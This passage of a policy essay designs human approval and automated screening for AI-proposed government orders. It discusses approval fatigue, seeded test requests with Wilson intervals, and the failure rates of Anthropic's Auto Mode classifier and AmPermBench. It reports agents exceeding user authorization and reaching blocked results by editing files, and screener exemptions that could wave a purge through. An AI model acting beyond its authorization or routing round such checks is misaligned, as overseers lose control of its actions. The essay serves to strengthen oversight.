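### Reasons in the signer's own words

Requiring a signer to explain her decision may not make her think more carefully. *AI Watchdog* (2026), an MIT study, tested something similar with 150 people whose chatbot tried to steer them, for example towards a hotel that was worse and more expensive than the alternative. People followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations without help, 53.7% with a short warning at the right moment, and 63.0% when they also had to write a response to the warning. The last figure was not clearly different from either of the others.

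Writing added no measurable protection and may have weakened the warning. The researchers suggest that people who have to explain a choice may talk themselves into it, but they didn't test this. Unlike a signer, their participants also didn't have to answer to colleagues or a court.

Written reasons are still worth a few minutes because another signer can spot a mistaken assumption in them, and an auditor can later compare them with the evidence. Utah's judges must give a reason only when they refuse a warrant, which makes approval the easier choice. A ministry should require reasons for both approvals and refusals, and it could ask anyone approving an order to give the strongest argument against it and explain why they rejected that argument. The requirement stops working once signers paste in standard sentences, as the mortgage companies' employees effectively did, or have a chatbot write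 their reasons.

### Slower decisions and fewer of them

A minimum review time stops a signer from approving after only 39 seconds, but the signer can spend ten compulsory minutes answering email. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, participants saw the photograph immediately and the AI's suggestion 30 seconds later, so they had something to think about while they waited. A ministry should likewise show the facts immediately and delay the recommendation. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI advice in emergency medicine, cites an experiment in which people with more time were more likely to move away from an AI's wrong predictions.

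Some newer evidence supports limiting the number of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it about 17% of the time early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

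This is closer to a measured fatigue curve than the simulation and the code-review data described earlier. Selection may explain part of the drop, since testers who click through prompts quickly also see more of them. The starting point is arguably more worrying than the decline, because even with a limit of ten prompts, testers would still approve five out of six dangerous commands.

Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of individual prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. People may take a few large decisions more seriously than many small ones, although rejecting a plan can also mean asking for changes. If each signer in the ministry handled at most ten requests a day, the rest would have to wait or go to another trained signer. Requesters would then be tempted to combine unrelated actions into one request to use fewer places in the queue,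 so the software should reject such bundles.

A waiting period holds an approved action for a fixed time, during which a signer can stop it. The argument for waiting periods rests more on cases such as the thefts at Bybit and Drift than on experiments. A delay helps only if someone who can recognize the fault looks at the pending action. Three more days would not have helped Bybit's staff if they had checked only the false page. A delay can also encourage signers to approve carelessly, because they expect somebody else to object in time.

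### Fake threats in the luggage

Airport screeners rarely see weapons, and people overlook things they rarely see. Cymek describes a countermeasure called threat image projection, in which the X-ray system adds fake threats to the images. A screener might see a gun in a suitcase that contains only clothes. Whether she flags the gun or misses it, the system then tells her it was a test. The fakes make threats less rare, and the airport can use her responses to calculate a catch rate.

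A ministry can do the same by inserting seeded test requests, which signers should refuse. The difficulty is that signers see far fewer requests than screeners see bags. Suppose a signer catches 18 of 20 seeded requests, or 90%. The Wilson formula, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty, gives the interval

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n the number of tests, and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.9 and n = 20, the catch rate could be anywhere from 70% to 97%. A signer at the bottom of that range lets through ten times as many bad requests as one at the top.

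If she caught 180 of 200, the interval would shrink to between 85% and 93%, but 200 tests would take ten years at 20 a year. Pooling five signers' results gives 100 tests a year, enough to tell roughly how good the group is, though the average could obscure one careless member's results. Testing can therefore reveal that signers are doing very badly much sooner than it can prove that they are doing well. Anthropic's testers refused 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, so their true refusal rate was almost certainly between 12% and 16%.

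The measured catch rate also depends on how closely the tests resemble real abuse. Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous, but someone planning a purge would make the order look routine. If signers miss 5% of obvious bad requests and 55% of subtle ones, as in the earlier example, a ministry that seeds only obvious ones will measure a 95% catch rate and greatly overestimate how well its signers catch subtle abuse. People who know the signers' screens and habits should design the tests, drawing on past cases. Some tests should pair an accurate briefing with an improper purpose, and others a legitimate purpose with the wrong list.

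Pressure is much harder to simulate in a test. A test request can go out in a minister's name if he agrees, but a signer who refuses it may find out within minutes that it was only a test, so she doesn't learn what happens to people who refuse his real requests.

Nobody should be able to execute a test by mistake. The Claude Code experiment changed only the text of the prompt, and the dangerous command never ran. That was safe for a study, but a ministry shouldn't copy it, because a system that can show signers one command while running another has the weakness that thieves exploited at Bybit. It would be better for the test office to register the digest of each seeded request beforehand with the gateway, the software that executes approved actions. The gateway would refuse to execute any registered request, however many signatures it had. As a second barrier, the command should refer to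 accounts that have no powers.

Signers may also start to assume that every suspicious request is a test. This does no harm if they refuse the request, but they might not bother to report it. Each refusal should therefore trigger the same investigation, which stops if the test office confirms that it sent the request.

### Software that approves the routine requests

People get worse at reviewing requests as the number grows, so software could approve the routine ones and leave the rest to them. Auto Mode in Claude Code is the best-documented example. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, file reads and edits within the user's project go ahead without review. A separate classifier model checks everything else, quickly at first and then with longer reasoning for the actions it flags. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations,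 so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

Most blocked actions don't go to a person. The agent is told that the action was blocked and looks for a safer way, and the system asks for human approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A ministry would want a blocked suspension to reach the signers the first time, since repeated attempts are a warning sign.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its own employees' agents, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

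Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, built a harder test called AmPermBench, with 128 tasks in which the user's goal is clear but the permitted scope or the risk isn't. Auto Mode let through 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authorization. One reason was that the classifier never saw file edits within the project, which made up 36.8% of all actions that changed something. When an agent couldn't use the expected command, it often got the same result by editing a file.

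Even among the 160 actions the classifier examined, it missed 70.3% of the bad ones and blocked 31.9% of the sound ones, so it flagged bad actions no more often than sound ones. Ji and colleagues ran the test in April 2026 and stress that its tasks are very different from ordinary work. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier, whose miss rate against artificial attacks devised with the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%.

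The two sets of error rates would affect signers very differently. Suppose a screener examines 10,000 requests, 100 of them bad, and refers the ones it flags.

| Error rates | Bad requests referred | Sound requests referred | Bad requests approved unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's figures | 83 | 40 | 17 |
| AmPermBench, examined actions only | 30 | 3,158 | 70 |

With Anthropic's rates, two-thirds of the requests signers see are bad, so they have a good reason to read them. With the AmPermBench rates, signers still see thousands of requests, 1% of which are bad, and most of the bad requests never reach signers.

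Good screening doesn't ensure that people review actions carefully. In Yan's experiment, participants approved 46% of the unauthorized actions that the model referred to them. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and testers refused only six that it would have allowed. If either could have stopped a command, the combined catch rate would have been 89.6%. Those testers were clicking through prompts during other work, so trained signers should catch more of the commands that the classifier misses. Anthropic, which benefits when its agents run without interruption, still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to infrastructure themselves.

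### Who controls the screener?

Whoever writes the screener's rules decides what the signers never see. In Auto Mode, Anthropic writes the fixed part of the instructions. The customer can specify which systems to trust, what to block and what to exempt, and an administrator can switch the mode off for a whole organization. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) notes that settings files inside a project can't turn Auto Mode on. Otherwise, someone who controlled the files could choose how closely anyone checked the agent working on them.

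An official in the ministry who could edit the exemptions might add "account suspensions requested by the minister's office", and the order against 12,000 people would go through as routine. Changing the screener's rules or its underlying model should therefore require the full quorum and a waiting period. A rule that a person can verify, such as "any order affecting more than 100 accounts always goes to the signers", is safer than a model's judgement about what is routine.

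The ministry would also have to change what the screener checks. Auto Mode mainly checks whether the user authorized an action, and an official who orders a purge has clearly authorized it. Anthropic also designed the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the organization. A government would need similar rules about courts, auditors and elections that apply no matter who gives the order.

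If one company supplies both the AI system and the screener, the same hidden flaw or loyalty could affect both. *AI Watchdog* calls for independent audits of any system that monitors another. But a screener is easier to test than a person, because fatigue doesn't affect it and an auditor can run thousands of seeded requests through it in a day.

### From first notice to execution

Suppose the order to suspend the 12,000 officials arrives at nine in the morning. Under a standing rule, the system immediately blocks logins to the 40 hijacked accounts for 24 hours at a time. The other 11,960 suspensions can wait, because the evidence against those officials is a year of failed logins.

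| Time | Step | Failure it addresses | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, 9:00 | The gateway fixes the list and the command with a digest and notifies all five signers | Later changes, or a requester who picks lenient signers | The order may be bad from the start |
| Days 1 and 2 | A records officer, an engineer and a lawyer certify their parts, and the signers' office prepares its own briefing | A missing legal basis, or a one-sided account | False records that everyone relies on |
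| Day 3, 9:00 | Each signer reads the trusted card, opens 30 records of her choice, and records a first decision with reasons | Deference to the AI or to colleagues | A careless first answer |
| Day 3, 10:00 | She reads both briefings, with the order's combined consequences, and answers five questions | Misunderstanding | Facts that nobody asked about |
| Day 3, 11:00 | The signers compare their reasons, then vote without seeing each other's votes, and two refusals block the order | A fault that only one of them noticed | Fear, or agreement with the purge |
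| Day 3, noon, to day 6, noon | The heads of the affected offices receive notice, and any signer can stop the order | Harm that only insiders would recognize | Office heads who stay silent |
| Day 6, noon | The gateway checks the digest, the signatures and any withdrawals, and executes the first 100 suspensions | An altered or withdrawn order | Lost time that nobody can give back |

The process takes a little over five days. Each signer spends two hours and 40 minutes on it, or about 13 hours for all five. If the certificates and the second briefing take another 21 hours, the total is 34 hours of work, or about ten seconds for each official on the list.

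An attentive signer would probably object in the first hour of day 3, when the card shows 310 names from the electoral commission. If a second signer agrees, the order ends, and the official can submit a narrower one. Routine requests shouldn't go through this process. For a password reset, an automated check and an occasional seeded test are enough.

### Will anyone follow this in a crisis?

One objection is that the ministry will abandon the procedure as soon as an emergency arises, when a leader could most easily disguise a purge as a security measure. People skip such steps even when nothing is urgent. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people tended to like and trust the designs with which they performed worst when the AI was wrong.

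Most of the delay falls on actions that aren't urgent. The standing rule has already blocked the 40 hijacked accounts, and if the attack spreads, the signers can extend that temporary block without deciding about all 12,000 people that night.

The ministry can also decide in advance what to give up first. The three-day wait causes the most delay and should go first in a real emergency. The ministry can even let approvers see the AI's recommendation before they judge for themselves, because *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* cites a study suggesting that people under time pressure may do better that way. The digest, the count by office and the rule that two refusals block an order take almost no time, so urgency is no reason to drop them. Asking doctors for their own answer first added about a minute per case in the trial by Everett and colleagues, which is a short enough delay for most emergencies.

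Someone other than the requester should have to declare the emergency. Any approval under the shorter procedure should expire after a day unless the signers confirm it under the full one. Regular drills would also help, since people who have never used the shorter procedure may skip all of its steps in an emergency.

These replies deal well with signers who rush in good faith, but they do much less against a leader who can dismiss the signers or order an administrator to disable the gateway. The gateway could at least alert a court and parliament whenever anyone switches it off, so that the leader couldn't have it disabled secretly.
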